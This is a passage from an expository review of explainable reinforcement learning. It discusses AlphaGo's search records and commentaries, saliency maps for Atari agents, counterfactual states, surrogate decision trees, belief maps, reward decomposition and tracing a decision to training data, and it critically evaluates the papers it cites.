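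Fan Hui, the European champion whom AlphaGo had beaten, gives such an answer in his commentary on the fifth game (Fan 2016, *Challenge Match*). He says AlphaGo's move 60 would have failed earlier in the game, and shows a sequence in which the usual refutation no longer works because White can now rescue some apparently dead stones on the left. Anyone who follows the sequence can see why the move had become playable.

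Egri-Nagy and Törmänen (2020) write in *The Game Is Not over Yet* that a player learns most from a program's continuation when they could have had the idea themselves but missed a key move later in the sequence. The continuation shows them that move, and they already understand the rest.

The search record often has the least information about the moves people want to know about. The search runs most of its simulations on moves it already rates highly, so an alternative that a professional expected may have only a handful of visits and a very short continuation. The player can put the alternative on the board and start a new search there. This may well reveal what is wrong with the move, but the reasons in this new record played no part in the original decision.

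A principal variation is also only AlphaGo's current best line, which can change because the program searches again on every turn. In one position from the fifth game, nearly every commentator expected White to answer a certain Black move aggressively, while AlphaGo's principal variation had White quietly extending. Fan notes that AlphaGo might still have chosen a different move if Lee had played the Black move.

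### Numbers from the program and reasons from people

The commentaries, which DeepMind released in September 2016, are the best public evidence of what people could learn from AlphaGo's data. *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries After “Exhaustive Analysis”* (Garlock, 2016) reports that Fan wrote them with analysis from Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang, two of China's leading professionals, and that they include the program's assessments from the time of play. Garlock quotes one finding, that AlphaGo "prefers White", which describes the program's estimates without giving a reason for them.

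Fan could give AlphaGo's win rate at each stage of the fifth game, in which it played White: 56% after move 26, above 70% after move 68, 84% after move 90 and 92% at move 144. He could also give the moves AlphaGo would have preferred for Lee. But to explain why a move was good, he has to rely on people. To support AlphaGo's assessment of the opening, he cites the Chinese professional Nie Weiping, who mentally removed pairs of stones from the board to show that Black's remaining stones worked together inefficiently.

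Fan particularly admired move 40, a jump towards the centre. He explains that it loosely connected White's groups on the left and right, limited Black at the top and began to enclose the whole centre. A player could use this explanation to look for similar moves in other games. It may also describe what raised the network's evaluation, but Fan doesn't connect it to the program's calculations, so it could be a rationalisation.

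The data did help with the stranger move 58, an exchange after which one of AlphaGo's own groups died. Fan found in the data that the win rate had hardly changed, though a commentator could easily have called the exchange a blunder. Training rewarded AlphaGo for winning by any margin, so a move that loses points doesn't have to lower its win rate. The steady win rate is good evidence that losing the group did not much change the program's evaluation. But it doesn't show whether AlphaGo sacrificed the group deliberately or chose carelessly between two lines it rated about equally. Fan is unsure. He suggests that AlphaGo may have been aiming for the profit it soon made at the bottom of the board, and also that it may have missed a chance to finish the game.

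### Where the explanation stops

Move B's value of 0.12 in the example comes from the positions where its simulations ended, which AlphaGo would evaluate with rollouts and the value network. One could replay a rollout, but it is a game between two weak players, so it does little to show why a position is good or bad. The value network outputs only a single number. The record can therefore show that AlphaGo rated one move above another because it rated the later positions higher, but not why it rated those positions higher.

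Egri-Nagy, a mathematician, and Törmänen, of the Japan Go Association, think this is a serious limit. In their view, the only explanation a Go engine can provide for a move is an estimated winning probability and perhaps an estimated score, and people can't work out those numbers themselves. They say an engine's move more often comes from its superior evaluation of the whole board than from a trick that a sequence of moves would reveal, and that this evaluation is hard to put into human terms.

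Egri-Nagy and Törmänen point out that strong players may struggle to learn from an engine. Such a player's moves may all be good, with the engine's choices each a little better. If the difference depends on a complicated position across the whole board, the player may be unable to learn anything from the engine's suggestion. The player can memorise long sequences that the engine rates as fair, but may be lost as soon as an opponent deviates from them. They add that human teachers can still explain why a move is good or bad, which engines can't do.

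They present this as an observation about how players use engines and don't test it. It also makes human explanation sound more reliable than it is. Earlier in the article, they say that Go knowledge is hard to put into words and that players often justify a move by saying it felt right. Human players, like AlphaGo, therefore often rely on judgements they can't explain. But a good teacher can usually give some reasons, such as which group is weak and what the opponent threatens to do to it.

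Engines can also supply more than win rates if people query them the right way. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen (2023), in *The cost of passing*, measure the urgency of a move by how many points a player would lose by passing instead, which makes it a contrastive measure with passing as the foil. It could help a player see that a position needs attention now, which is part of what a teacher would say, but it doesn't identify the threat.

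### Did merging the networks make AlphaGo harder to explain?

Park (2022) argues in *How to Make AlphaGo's Children Explainable* that AlphaGo's successors became harder to explain when DeepMind merged the policy and value networks into one.

Park compares the two networks to two steps in human reasoning. The policy network suggests candidate moves, which he likens to abduction, the step in which a person comes up with a hypothesis. The value network judges the results, which he likens to inference to the best explanation, where a person picks the hypothesis that best accounts for the facts. As long as different networks did these jobs, people could in principle make sense of a move by looking at what each had contributed. DeepMind chose to merge the networks and so, Park argues, chose to make the later programs less explainable. He labels several premises as his own assumptions, including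 both comparisons with human reasoning, and goes on to examine them.

A position from one of the games against Fan Hui shows how separate policy and value networks can distinguish a conventional move from one the program evaluates as strong. The policy network gave 60% to a move at the bottom of the board and 35% to an invasion in the lower right corner. The value network gave the invasion its highest rating, 54%, and rated the bottom move very low. An observer can briefly explain the difference by saying that most people would play at the bottom, but AlphaGo evaluated the corner as better.

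AlphaGo Zero's single network still outputs both move probabilities and a value, so the same comparison remains possible. But AlphaGo Zero trained without human games, so its probabilities don't estimate human play, and DeepMind could not have obtained the 1 in 10,000 figure from them. This makes the program harder to explain to people, but merging the networks didn't cause it. Merging has a less visible effect. Both outputs now depend on the same internal layers, so it is harder to say which part of the network suggests moves and which part judges them.

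One of the article's anonymous reviewers found it plausible that merging the networks had made the programs less explainable, but objected that DeepMind may not have intended this effect. DeepMind certainly intended to merge the networks, but the reduced explainability could have been a side effect. Park prints the objection in a note and says that he can't yet answer it.

DeepMind's stated reasons for the merger support the reviewer. In the comparison Park quotes from the AlphaGo Zero paper, the combined network was slightly worse at predicting moves but better at predicting the winner, and it added around 600 Elo points. DeepMind attributed the gain partly to more efficient computation but mainly to learning one representation for both tasks. The gain is enough to explain the decision to merge the networks. It also casts doubt on Park's assumption that the later programs are less explainable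 because they are stronger. They became stronger for several reasons at once, and longer training, for example, doesn't in itself remove anything an observer could use.

### Move 78

Lee won the fourth game, on 13 March, with a move that became almost as famous as move 37. He was behind, playing White, when he played a wedge at move 78, placing a stone between two of AlphaGo's near the centre of the board. Players soon called it the "Touch of God" (London Review of Books, 2016). According to Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge*, AlphaGo's reply at move 79 was a mistake. AlphaGo resigned after 180 moves.

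AlphaGo's own estimates did not reveal the trouble in time. Hassabis tweeted during the game that AlphaGo "thought it was doing well, but got confused on move 87", according to *Go champion Lee Se-dol strikes back to beat Google’s DeepMind AI* (2016). "Thought" presumably refers to the program's estimate of its chance of winning. If so, AlphaGo chose moves 79, 81, 83 and 85 using evaluations that were too favourable. The same article says commentators wondered whether AlphaGo's baffling moves were mistakes or unusual strategies that would work out later. They had good reason to be unsure, since move 37 had also looked like a mistake.

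The low prior that DeepMind reported for move 78 may be part of the explanation. The search uses the same formula for the opponent's replies as for its own moves, and a reply with a prior of 0.0001 can go unvisited for thousands of simulations. Before Lee played the wedge, AlphaGo may have searched it little or not at all. But this can't explain the mistake at move 79, because Lee's stone was already on the board and the search no longer had to find it. The program must also have misjudged the positions that followed. Aja Huang, the DeepMind researcher who placed AlphaGo's stones during the match, said in June of that year that the team had fixed the weakness and that the program would now keep Black's lead after move 78. If that is right, the wedge was not a winning move against correct play.

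The record of move 79 would still faithfully explain why AlphaGo played it, because the visit counts and values in it produced the move. Unlike a rationalisation, the record wouldn't justify the move, because the values were wrong.

An observer with only the search records would have struggled to tell the two famous moves apart, because both were surprising and the program's estimates were favourable each time. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen cite the fourth game as an example of an engine misjudging a position, and say that such errors are specific to particular networks and don't appear every time. A second program can therefore be a useful check, although programs that learn in similar ways could share a blind spot. Move 37 has passed such a check, since KataGo, which has a different network, also chose it.

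## Explanations of single actions made after training

An agent that plays without search produces no record like AlphaGo's visit counts, so researchers have to explain a single action from the trained network and its behaviour. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers published up to 2024 and sorts them by whether they explain a whole policy, a sequence of actions or one action in one situation.

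Three kinds of methods are used to explain single actions. Saliency maps highlight the parts of the input that most affect the network's output. Counterfactual states show a change to the situation that would have changed the action. Surrogate policies are simpler, readable models that imitate the network. Saulières classifies surrogates as explanations of whole policies, because the explanation of any single action follows from the readable model.

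### Saliency maps

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, introduced a saliency method for agents that play Atari games from the pixels on the screen. To measure how much a spot on the screen matters, the method blurs a small area around it and runs the network again. Blurring the ball in Pong makes its position less certain, whereas covering it with a grey square would add a new object to the picture. The saliency of the spot is

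S = ½ Σ (z − z′)²

Here z is the score, or logit, that the network gives an action before it converts the scores into probabilities, z′ is that action's score after the blur, and the sum is over all actions. Repeating this every five pixels produces a heat map of the frame. A second map shows how much each blur changes the network's value estimate.

Blurring a bright spot doesn't always change the agent's action. Suppose the network scores "up" at 2 and "down" at 1. If blurring the ball changes the scores to 1 and 2, S is 1 and the agent now prefers "down". If blurring the scoreboard instead raises them to 3 and 2, S is again 1, but the action probabilities stay the same because they depend only on the difference between the scores. Greydanus and colleagues computed S from the scores because this gave sharper maps than using the probabilities.

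Their Pong agent beat the built-in opponent over 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent couldn't return. After watching it play, the team thought the agent was luring the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aiming at the top. But as the ball approached, the map showed the agent's own paddle and very little else, not even the ball. The team concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that worked because the opponent was fully predictable. The map is equally consistent with the agent working out the ball's position from earlier frames, since the network had a memory and the method blurs only the current frame.

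In Space Invaders, the maps highlighted an alien before the agent shot at it, which the team took as evidence that the agent was aiming. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, strong agents dig a tunnel through the wall so the ball can bounce around behind it. The value estimate became sensitive to the far left of the wall shortly before the agent dug there.

The team knew the right answer in advance in only one experiment. They added pixels to the top of the screen that encoded the move a strong agent would make, and trained networks to predict that agent's moves. Control networks received random pixels instead. The two kinds played equally convincingly, but their saliency maps were clearly different. Among 31 students shown videos of both, the share who judged the control agent's strategy more robust rose from 35.5% to 58.1% once they saw the maps. Saliency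 can therefore reveal a strong dependence on something separate from the rest of the screen. Most questions about agents are harder to answer, because the ball, the paddles and the score all change together.

### Testing the maps by changing the game

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, found that researchers had used saliency maps to make 46 claims about agents in 11 papers. Forty of the claims were proposed explanations of what the agent had learned, but only three came with further experimental evidence. Some could not be tested, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

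They then turned three interpretations of their own agents' maps into testable hypotheses. Each stated what was salient, what the agent had supposedly learned and what behaviour this produced. They tested these hypotheses in versions of Breakout and Amidar whose internal state they could set. This meant they could move the bricks and have the game render the new screen, whereas blurring produces an image the game would never render.

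In Breakout, the tunnel through the brick wall was highly salient, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the saliency should follow the tunnel when it moves. When the researchers shifted the bricks sideways, the tunnel became less salient on the left and more salient on the right. Moving the ball and paddle along with the tunnel did not restore the original pattern. The saliency therefore depended on the tunnel's position, which is evidence against the agent having learned to recognise tunnels in general. It may still have learned to exploit a tunnel in one particular place.

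In Amidar, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's character. Because the game is deterministic, the agent might have been using the score to tell how far along a memorised route it was. The researchers repeatedly reset the score to zero, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. The agent earned less reward, typically because it died early, and how much less depended on the change. But the score stayed about as salient as before, and changes in saliency correlated only weakly with changes in reward (coefficients from 0.04 to 0.27). The saliency maps correctly indicated that the score mattered, but they could not show how, since they looked much the same whether the agent played well or badly.

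The remaining hypothesis was that the agent avoided enemies by watching for those nearby. It was based on close enemies seeming more salient, but measurements over 1,000 frames showed no consistent relationship between distance and saliency. One of the five enemies tended to be more salient when it was close (a correlation of −0.28), but the correlation almost disappeared (−0.03) when the researchers moved the enemies.

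Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are useful for suggesting explanations but can't establish them. They tested one learning algorithm on two games, so we can't tell from their results how often such explanations are wrong.

### Newer evaluations of attribution

Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, respond to this criticism by combining saliency with interventions. They add up the saliency of each object over a fixed set of frames and compare groups of agents. In Breakout, agents trained with two related algorithms, DQN and QR-DQN, ended up with about 60% of their saliency on the bricks, compared with about 20% for agents trained with two other algorithms, A2C and PPO. When the team changed the colour of the bricks, the DQN and QR-DQN agents lost almost all their score at some points in training,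 while the A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. Changing the score display and the wall above the bricks had no measurable effect on any of the agents.

Here, saliency correctly indicated which agents would fail, and three other saliency methods showed the same pattern. But the result comes from averages over many frames, so it doesn't explain any particular move. Beylier and colleagues state that saliency alone can't establish that the policy uses a feature.

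A Pong experiment shows why the intervention is necessary. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) obtained maps that highlighted the ball and both paddles. When they hid the opponent's paddle, the agents played no better than chance, even though the ball was still visible. The built-in opponent follows the ball so closely that their vertical positions are more than 99% correlated, so an agent can play well by following the opponent. The maps correctly included the opponent's paddle but didn't indicate that the agents couldn't play without it.

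Other researchers use Shapley values to attribute actions to features of the state, such as an object's position. Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide a total among contributors according to how much each one adds on average when it joins the others. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) separates a feature's influence on the agent's behaviour, on the outcome and on the agent's prediction of the outcome. In the corridor, for example, the agent that always steps right doesn't use its position to choose an action, but its value estimate may depend on how far it is from square 7.

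*Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that Shapley values for outcomes divide among the features the difference in expected return between an agent that can use every feature and one that can use none. To hide a feature, the calculation averages the agent's policy over the states the agent normally visits that match the remaining features. *BXRL* (2026) points out that if knowing a feature doesn't help the agent decide, the feature can therefore get zero importance even when it is central to how the environment works.

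Shapley values divide the credit by consistent rules, but they can't reveal a dependence that doesn't show up in the data. For example, both corridor agents stepped right in every state they visited in training. Averaging over those states changes nothing, so every feature gets a value of zero for both agents. But if someone moves the coin, its position determines what the coin-seeking agent does.

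All these evaluations are limited because nobody knows the true mechanism inside a trained network. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (Maier, Bayer and Krauss, 2026) presents a system whose every step is known, a software version of the Atari console that exactly reproduces the memory and screens of 64 games. Researchers can apply gradient-based saliency methods to it, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in the input, and check whether a method correctly traces, say, the path from the joystick to the screen. Maier and colleagues have not yet used it to test explanations of trained agents, and a method that works on a console could still fail on a neural network.

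### Counterfactual states

A saliency map shows which parts of the input the network is sensitive to, but not what would have changed the action. Counterfactual methods look for a specific change to the state that would make the agent act differently. *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) finds the smallest such change by searching outwards from the original state.

Their method describes a state as a list of factors, such as a taxi's coordinates and its passenger's location. The distance between two states is the sum of the differences in their numerical factors, plus one for each non-numerical factor that differs. The search starts with the states one unit away from the state being explained and continues outwards from those in which the agent takes the same action. This connected set of states is the robustness region. The nearest states in which the agent takes a different action are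 the minimal counterfactuals.

The method was tested on a simulated taxi that has to collect a passenger from one of four landmarks and drive to another. In one state, the taxi was at the passenger's landmark, and the trained agent picked the passenger up. The robustness region contained just three states, which differed only in the destination. Moving the taxi by one square or putting the passenger elsewhere changed the action. A competent agent should behave this way, since the destination doesn't affect whether the passenger can get in.

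In another state, the trained agent drove south towards the passenger, and the region contained 125 states. A half-trained agent wrongly drove north there, and any change to the state altered its action. A small region can therefore mean that the agent is appropriately precise or that it is confused, and to tell which, we have to look at which changes alter the action.

The method only needs the policy's action in each state, so its results are exact for a policy that always picks the same action in the same state. The results show only which states lead to which actions, so the grid robot's table and the route-finding program from the earlier example would have identical robustness regions, although only one of them plans. The results also depend on the user's choice of factors. In the taxi example, moving the passenger to a landmark across the map counts as one unit, the same as moving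 the taxi by one square.

This approach can distinguish the two corridor agents. When the coin-seeking agent is on square 4, the nearest coin position that makes it turn left is square 3. No coin position does this for the agent that always steps right.

#### Could the altered state occur in play?

The corridor example works because the search includes coin positions that never came up in training. Elashkin and Grumberg acknowledge that some of their altered states may be impossible to reach from the original one. Such states can still help show what the action depends on. But the network may also behave oddly in states unlike those in its training, as a team including Lee found when testing trained agents in altered states of Amidar. In Go, changing the colour of one stone could make AlphaGo Zero's input contradictory, because the input also includes the recent history of the game.

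An impossible state is less useful to a system's operator who wants to know what could realistically have led to a different decision. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) compares four methods on an agent that moves bicycles between five stations in a simulated bike-sharing scheme. GANterfactual-RL trains a neural network to generate altered states. The three versions of RACCER look for states the agent could reach by acting differently. The researchers checked that no station held or lent more bikes than its capacity, and that shortages stayed below capacity.

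| Method | Altered states that passed the checks | Features changed | Time per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GANterfactual-RL | 82% | 69% | under 0.001 seconds, after hours of training |
| RACCER-HTS | 100% | 31% | 191 seconds |
| RACCER-Advance | 100% | 57% | 35 seconds |
| RACCER-Rewind | 100% | 59% | 71 seconds |

The reachable states were all possible, but they changed many features at once. Even RACCER-HTS changed about 12 of the 38 features on average. Moving bikes or letting time pass affects several features together, so the explanation can't show which of them made the agent decide differently. Changing as few features as possible is better for isolating a cause, but it may describe a situation that could never happen.

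Gajcin and colleagues accepted any change of action instead of requiring a particular alternative, so their explanations don't answer contrastive questions such as "why station 3 rather than station 4?". They also haven't tested whether the explanations help people.

### Surrogate policies

A decision tree chooses an action through a series of simple questions, such as whether the ball is above the paddle. If a tree plays like the network, people can follow its branches to see how it picks each move. The best-known way to build such a tree is VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama published in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018). It works as follows:

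1. Let the trained network play, and record its action in each state.
2. Fit a decision tree to these records.
3. Let the tree play, and record what the network would have done in each state the tree reaches.
4. Add the new records to the old ones, fit another tree and repeat. At the end, keep the best tree.

The tree has to play for itself because its mistakes lead to states that the network would have avoided, and it must learn what to do there. VIPER also gives more weight to states where a mistake would greatly reduce the return. *MAVIPER* (2022) gives this weight as the state's value minus the value of its worst action. On square 4 of the corridor, stepping right is worth 7 and stepping left and then returning is worth 5, so the weight is 2. If a step left ended the episode with a return of −100, the weight would be 107, and the tree would be much more likely to choose the correct action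 on that square.

The tree still only approximates the network's policy. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) notes that the tree plays badly if that policy is hard to express as a tree. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) finds that VIPER's trees don't achieve the best possible balance between size and performance. Some branches may therefore come from how VIPER built the tree and correspond to nothing in the network.

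Even perfect agreement wouldn't show that the tree and the network choose actions for the same reasons. In Pong, a tree that follows the ball and one that follows the opponent's paddle would usually make the same move. If the network followed the paddle but the tree extracted from it followed the ball, the tree would seem sensible and match most of the network's moves, but it would give the wrong reason for them. Hiding the opponent's paddle would expose the mistake, so surrogates need the same kind of test as saliency maps.

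### Using the readable model itself

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that developers should use models that people can understand in the first place. Rudin focuses mainly on areas such as criminal justice and healthcare, where explanations of opaque models could perpetuate bad practice and cause serious harm. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) goes further, questioning whether high-stakes decisions ever require an opaque model.

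The same argument applies to agents. If the tree itself chooses the actions, the branch it followed is an exact explanation of each action, because nothing else produced it. The field has partly moved in this direction. Saulières counts 54 works on policies that are readable by design and 34 on surrogates. But 20 of the 54 concern policies that break a task into subtasks, and only 12 of those 20 focus on making the policy understandable.

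Delfosse and colleagues built agents of this kind, called SCoBots. One program lists the objects on the screen, another calculates relations such as the distance between them, and a decision tree chooses the action. In a skiing game, the agent steered right because its horizontal distance from the left flag was more than 15 pixels. The Pong tree compared the heights of the two paddles, which is how the team discovered that agents were relying on the opponent. They removed the opponent from the tree's inputs and trained a new agent, which could play whether or not the opponent was visible.

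On nine Atari games, the trees did at least as well as ordinary deep networks, and slightly better on five, despite the usual objection that readable models perform worse. But the comparison favored the trees, which received almost perfect lists of objects taken from the game's memory. The researchers also removed irrelevant information and added extra rewards in some games. Without the calculated relations, the trees did worse on six of the nine games. Agents given deliberately noisy object lists still learned well in every game except Kangaroo, but they chose their actions with neural networks instead of trees.

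These results show that a readable policy can perform well when people can supply the right concepts in advance. But the tree's explanation is exact only from the list of objects onward. If a neural network produces that list from the pixels, that step is as opaque as before. Delfosse and colleagues note that Ms. Pac-Man would also need a description of the maze. A tree for Go would need concepts for judging the whole board, which would be hard to supply if Egri-Nagy and Törmänen are right about engines.

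## What explanations of whole trajectories can recover

An explanation of a single action leaves out what the agent expected the action to lead to. People usually mention this when they explain each other's behaviour, and the psychologist Bertram Malle estimates that about 70% of everyday explanations of actions refer to intentions. Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) cite this estimate in *What Did You Think Would Happen?* and ask whether researchers can work out the outcome a trained agent expects. They prove that, for one large class of agents, researchers can't work it out from the trained agent's values alone.

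### Two routes with the same value

The proof concerns agents that choose actions by estimating values. In Q-learning, the standard example, the agent estimates the value of every action in every state and, once trained, takes the action with the highest estimate.

The robot on the three-by-three grid shows how the proof works. Suppose we add a square to the left of its starting corner and start the robot there instead. It first has to step right into the corner, and can then go round the obstacle by the upper route, along the left and top edges, or by the lower route, along the bottom and right edges. Each move has a reward of −1, and reaching the goal adds 10.

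1. From the corner, both routes take four moves and have a return of 6. "Up" and "right" therefore both have a value of 6 there.
2. From the extra square, the return is 5 by either route, so the first step has a value of 5.
3. Two robots learn these values exactly. At the corner, where the values are tied, one robot always goes up and the other always goes right. Their value tables are still identical in every entry.
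4. A method that infers the expected route from the values has the same input for both robots, so it gives the same answer for both. That answer is wrong for at least one of them.

Yau and colleagues use a similar example, in which two routes lead to a final reward of 2. By their theorem, no post-hoc method can recover the expected outcome in an environment with more than one optimal policy. The value is the sum of everything the agent expects to gain, and different futures can have the same sum.

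### Recording expected states during training

Their remedy is to record the missing information while the agent learns. Alongside each action's value, Q(s, a), the program keeps a "belief map", H(s, a), which estimates how often the agent will be in each state and take each action there after taking action a in state s. It updates the two together:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

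H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α [1(s, a) + γ H(s′, a′) − H(s, a)]

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and a′ is the action with the highest estimated value in s′. The discount factor is γ, and α controls how far each update moves the estimates. The term 1(s, a) is a map with a 1 for the current state and action and a 0 everywhere else.

An action's value equals the sum of the entries in the belief map, each multiplied by the reward for that entry's state and action. This is true at the start, when all the values and maps are zero, and remains true throughout training because each update changes both in the same way.

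The first robot's map for the opening step has a 1 for each of the five moves along the upper route. The first four moves each have a reward of −1 and the last has a reward of 9, so the rewards add up to 5. The second robot's map has a 1 for each move along the lower route, where the rewards also add up to 5. The maps therefore differ even though the two robots' values are the same.

The team found a case of this ambiguity in the simulated taxi task, where comparing the belief maps of the best and second-best actions revealed two equally good routes. In blackjack, the maps helped explain why an agent trained on a small, fixed set of recorded experience stopped taking cards too early. Its map showed that it overestimated the chance of going over 21.

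The guarantee requires a table with an entry for every state and action. A deep network starts from random weights, so the value and the map don't initially agree, and the proof fails at its first step. Yau and colleagues also trained networks to produce belief maps and found them informative, but they warn that such a map could misrepresent an agent's intention and, in extreme cases, lead people to assign accountability wrongly.

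Even a correct map contains more than the agent's intentions, because it includes every outcome the agent expects. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proposes a test for which outcomes were intended. An agent intended an outcome of its action if some other action would have been just as good had it been guaranteed to cause the same outcome. Suppose a robot surgeon performs a risky operation and the patient dies. If withholding surgery were certain to kill the patient, it still wouldn't be as good as operating, so the robot didn't intend the death. Its belief map would still include death as a possible result of operating.

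### Which agents the proof covers

Yau and colleagues prove that post-hoc methods cannot generate explanations of this kind from a value-based agent's values alone when the environment has several equally good policies. They conclude that no post-hoc method could generate them, but their proof doesn't support that broader claim.

The problem can disappear if we know how the two robots break ties, because we can then run each one forward and see which route it takes. But this shows what the agent will do, which may differ from what it learned to expect. Running the blackjack agent forward with a fair deck would show how often it goes over 21, but not the exaggerated estimate that made it stop early.

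The proof also doesn't cover agents like the full AlphaGo, whose search record contains an expected continuation, the principal variation. It doesn't cover agents whose policy network outputs action probabilities without calculating values, either. The proof treats the agent as a table of values, but a deep network also has internal layers, which may contain information about the future that is missing from its outputs, so the theorem leaves open whether researchers could find a plan in those layers.

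### Splitting the value by type of reward

Researchers can also split an action's value by type of reward, a method called reward decomposition that Zoe Juozapaitis and colleagues proposed in 2019. As Yau and colleagues describe it, the agent receives a separate reward for each thing its designers care about, and an explanation shows which of these rewards make one action preferable to another.

For example, a delivery robot might choose between a short route across a wet floor and a longer dry one:

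| Route | Delivery | Time | Damage | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet floor | 10 | −3 | −4 | 3 |
| Dry floor | 10 | −5 | 0 | 5 |
| Dry minus wet | 0 | −2 | +4 | +2 |

The robot takes the dry route because the damage it expects to avoid outweighs the extra time. Both routes earn the same reward for the delivery, so the delivery doesn't explain why the robot prefers one over the other. If the robot always chooses the action with the highest total, the explanation is faithful, because these numbers produced the choice. An intervention confirms this, since with the damage column set to zero, the wet route would be worth 7 and the dry one 5, and the robot would switch to the wet route.

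This is a real cause of the action, but the explanation doesn't show where the robot expects to slip or whether the estimate of −4 is reasonable. Yau and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, which would show both the kind of reward and the states in which the agent expects it. Reward decomposition also requires a reward that divides into meaningful parts. AlphaGo's reward, which was only +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, doesn't.

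### Tracing a decision to training data

Another approach is to find the experience that led the agent to act as it does. *Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories* (Deshmukh, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2023) introduces a method for doing this with agents that learn only from previously recorded trajectories.

Finding the smallest set of trajectories whose removal changes the action would mean testing every set, which would take far too long, so the method groups similar trajectories into clusters. For each cluster, it trains a new agent on the data without that cluster. To explain a decision, it finds the new agent whose action differs most from the original agent's and attributes the decision to the cluster missing from that agent's data. If several agents are tied, it chooses the one whose training data changed least.

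In a grid world with 60 recorded trajectories, the method partly attributed one rightward step to trajectories that never passed near the agent's square. Leaving out any one of the ten clusters of trajectories changed the agent's action in only 2% to 14% of states.

The results in Seaquest, an Atari game in which the player steers a submarine, are harder to interpret. The new agents disagreed with the original in 90% to 94% of states, whichever of the eight clusters was missing. If removing any cluster changes nearly every action, the change may come from retraining on different data rather than from the behaviour in that cluster. Removing random sets of trajectories, matched in size to the clusters, would help to test this. Deshmukh and colleagues also write that the original agent's estimated return matched or exceeded those of all the new agents, but in their results two of the new Seaquest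 agents have higher estimates (87.3 and 89.2, against 86.0).

Deshmukh and colleagues asked ten people who understood the grid world to choose the trajectory that best explained an action. On average, 70% chose one that the method had selected. In a second task, though, people considered one of the method's selections no more relevant than a random trajectory. Agreement with people measures how plausible an explanation is, not whether it identifies what influenced the agent. When people and the method disagreed, either could equally have been wrong. Deshmukh and colleagues assume the method was right, and conclude that people failed to identify the factors that influenced the agent 30% of the time.

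Abdel Sadek, Nulli and colleagues (2024), in *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'*, tried to reproduce the work. The main claims mostly held in the grid world, but elsewhere the evidence was weak or did not support them. They also concluded that the original experiments were too limited to support the claim about human understanding.

Later work addresses two limits of the method. *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Rishav, Nath and colleagues, 2025) attributes actions to shorter segments, because a long trajectory can contain several different behaviours. *A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) traces behaviour to training data in agents that collect their own experience as they learn, as AlphaGo Zero did. This is a harder problem because leaving out an early game would change how the agent played afterwards, and so which later games it learned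 from.

When these attributions are correct, they identify experience without which the agent would have learned to act differently. But both corridor agents could have learned from the same episodes, so finding the influential ones wouldn't reveal whether the agent was heading for the coin.

### Behaviour with more than one objective

*TREX* (Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) adapts the same idea to agents that balance several objectives according to a user's preferences. In one test, a simulated two-legged robot called HalfCheetah has to run fast while saving energy. A user who weights speed and energy equally should get different behaviour from one who mainly wants speed.

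TREX starts with a trained expert agent and records 25 episodes for each set of preferences. It cuts them into segments of 20 steps, groups similar segments into clusters, and trains a smaller agent on all of them to imitate the expert. It then trains further agents, each with one cluster missing, and compares their returns. With equal weights in HalfCheetah, the results were:

| Training data | Return for speed | Return for saving energy |
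|---|---|---|
| All segments | 1,781 | 2,129 |
| Without cluster 0 | 2,387 | 1,813 |
| Without cluster 1 | 2,206 | 2,004 |
| Without cluster 2 | 1,273 | 2,360 |

In typical segments from cluster 0, the robot took small, slow hops, so it makes sense that leaving the cluster out produced a faster robot that used more energy. (The paper's discussion states this result the other way around.) Cluster 2 contained long, fast strides, and removing it made the robot slower. But cluster 1 also contained fast strides, and removing it made the robot faster. So a description based on a few typical segments doesn't reliably predict what a cluster contributes.

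When speed had three times the weight of energy, leaving out any one of the six clusters changed each return by less than 5%. No single cluster was essential to the robot's behaviour, perhaps because the remaining segments contained enough of the same movements.

Rajapakse and colleagues identify the clusters that matter most for the trade-off by looking for those whose removal raises one return and lowers the other. They reason that when both returns fall, the agent may have had too little good training data. This method can miss an important behaviour. In Ant, a four-legged robot had to travel along two axes at once, and one cluster contained fast diagonal movement. With equal weights, removing this cluster reduced the two returns by 14% and 13%, the largest overall change of any cluster, but its trade-off score was only 0.004. Rajapakse and colleagues recognised its importance by looking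 at the robot's movements.

A more basic problem is that these experiments explain the smaller imitator, which doesn't always behave like the expert. One test used Swimmer, where a jointed robot moves through a fluid. When energy had three times the weight of speed, the expert's return for speed was 51 and the imitator's was 70. This gap is almost as large as the biggest effect of removing a cluster, which lowered the imitator's return to 50. We may therefore learn little about the expert from an explanation of the imitator. Rajapakse and colleagues acknowledge the problem and propose making the imitation more accurate. They report no user study.

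### Finding the steps that predict the result

After a long game, a person may want to know which moves decided it. In *EDGE* (2021), Guo, Wu and colleagues look for the decisive steps in an episode by training a separate model to predict the final reward from the episode's record. The method needs only the states, actions and rewards, not access to the agent's policy or values.

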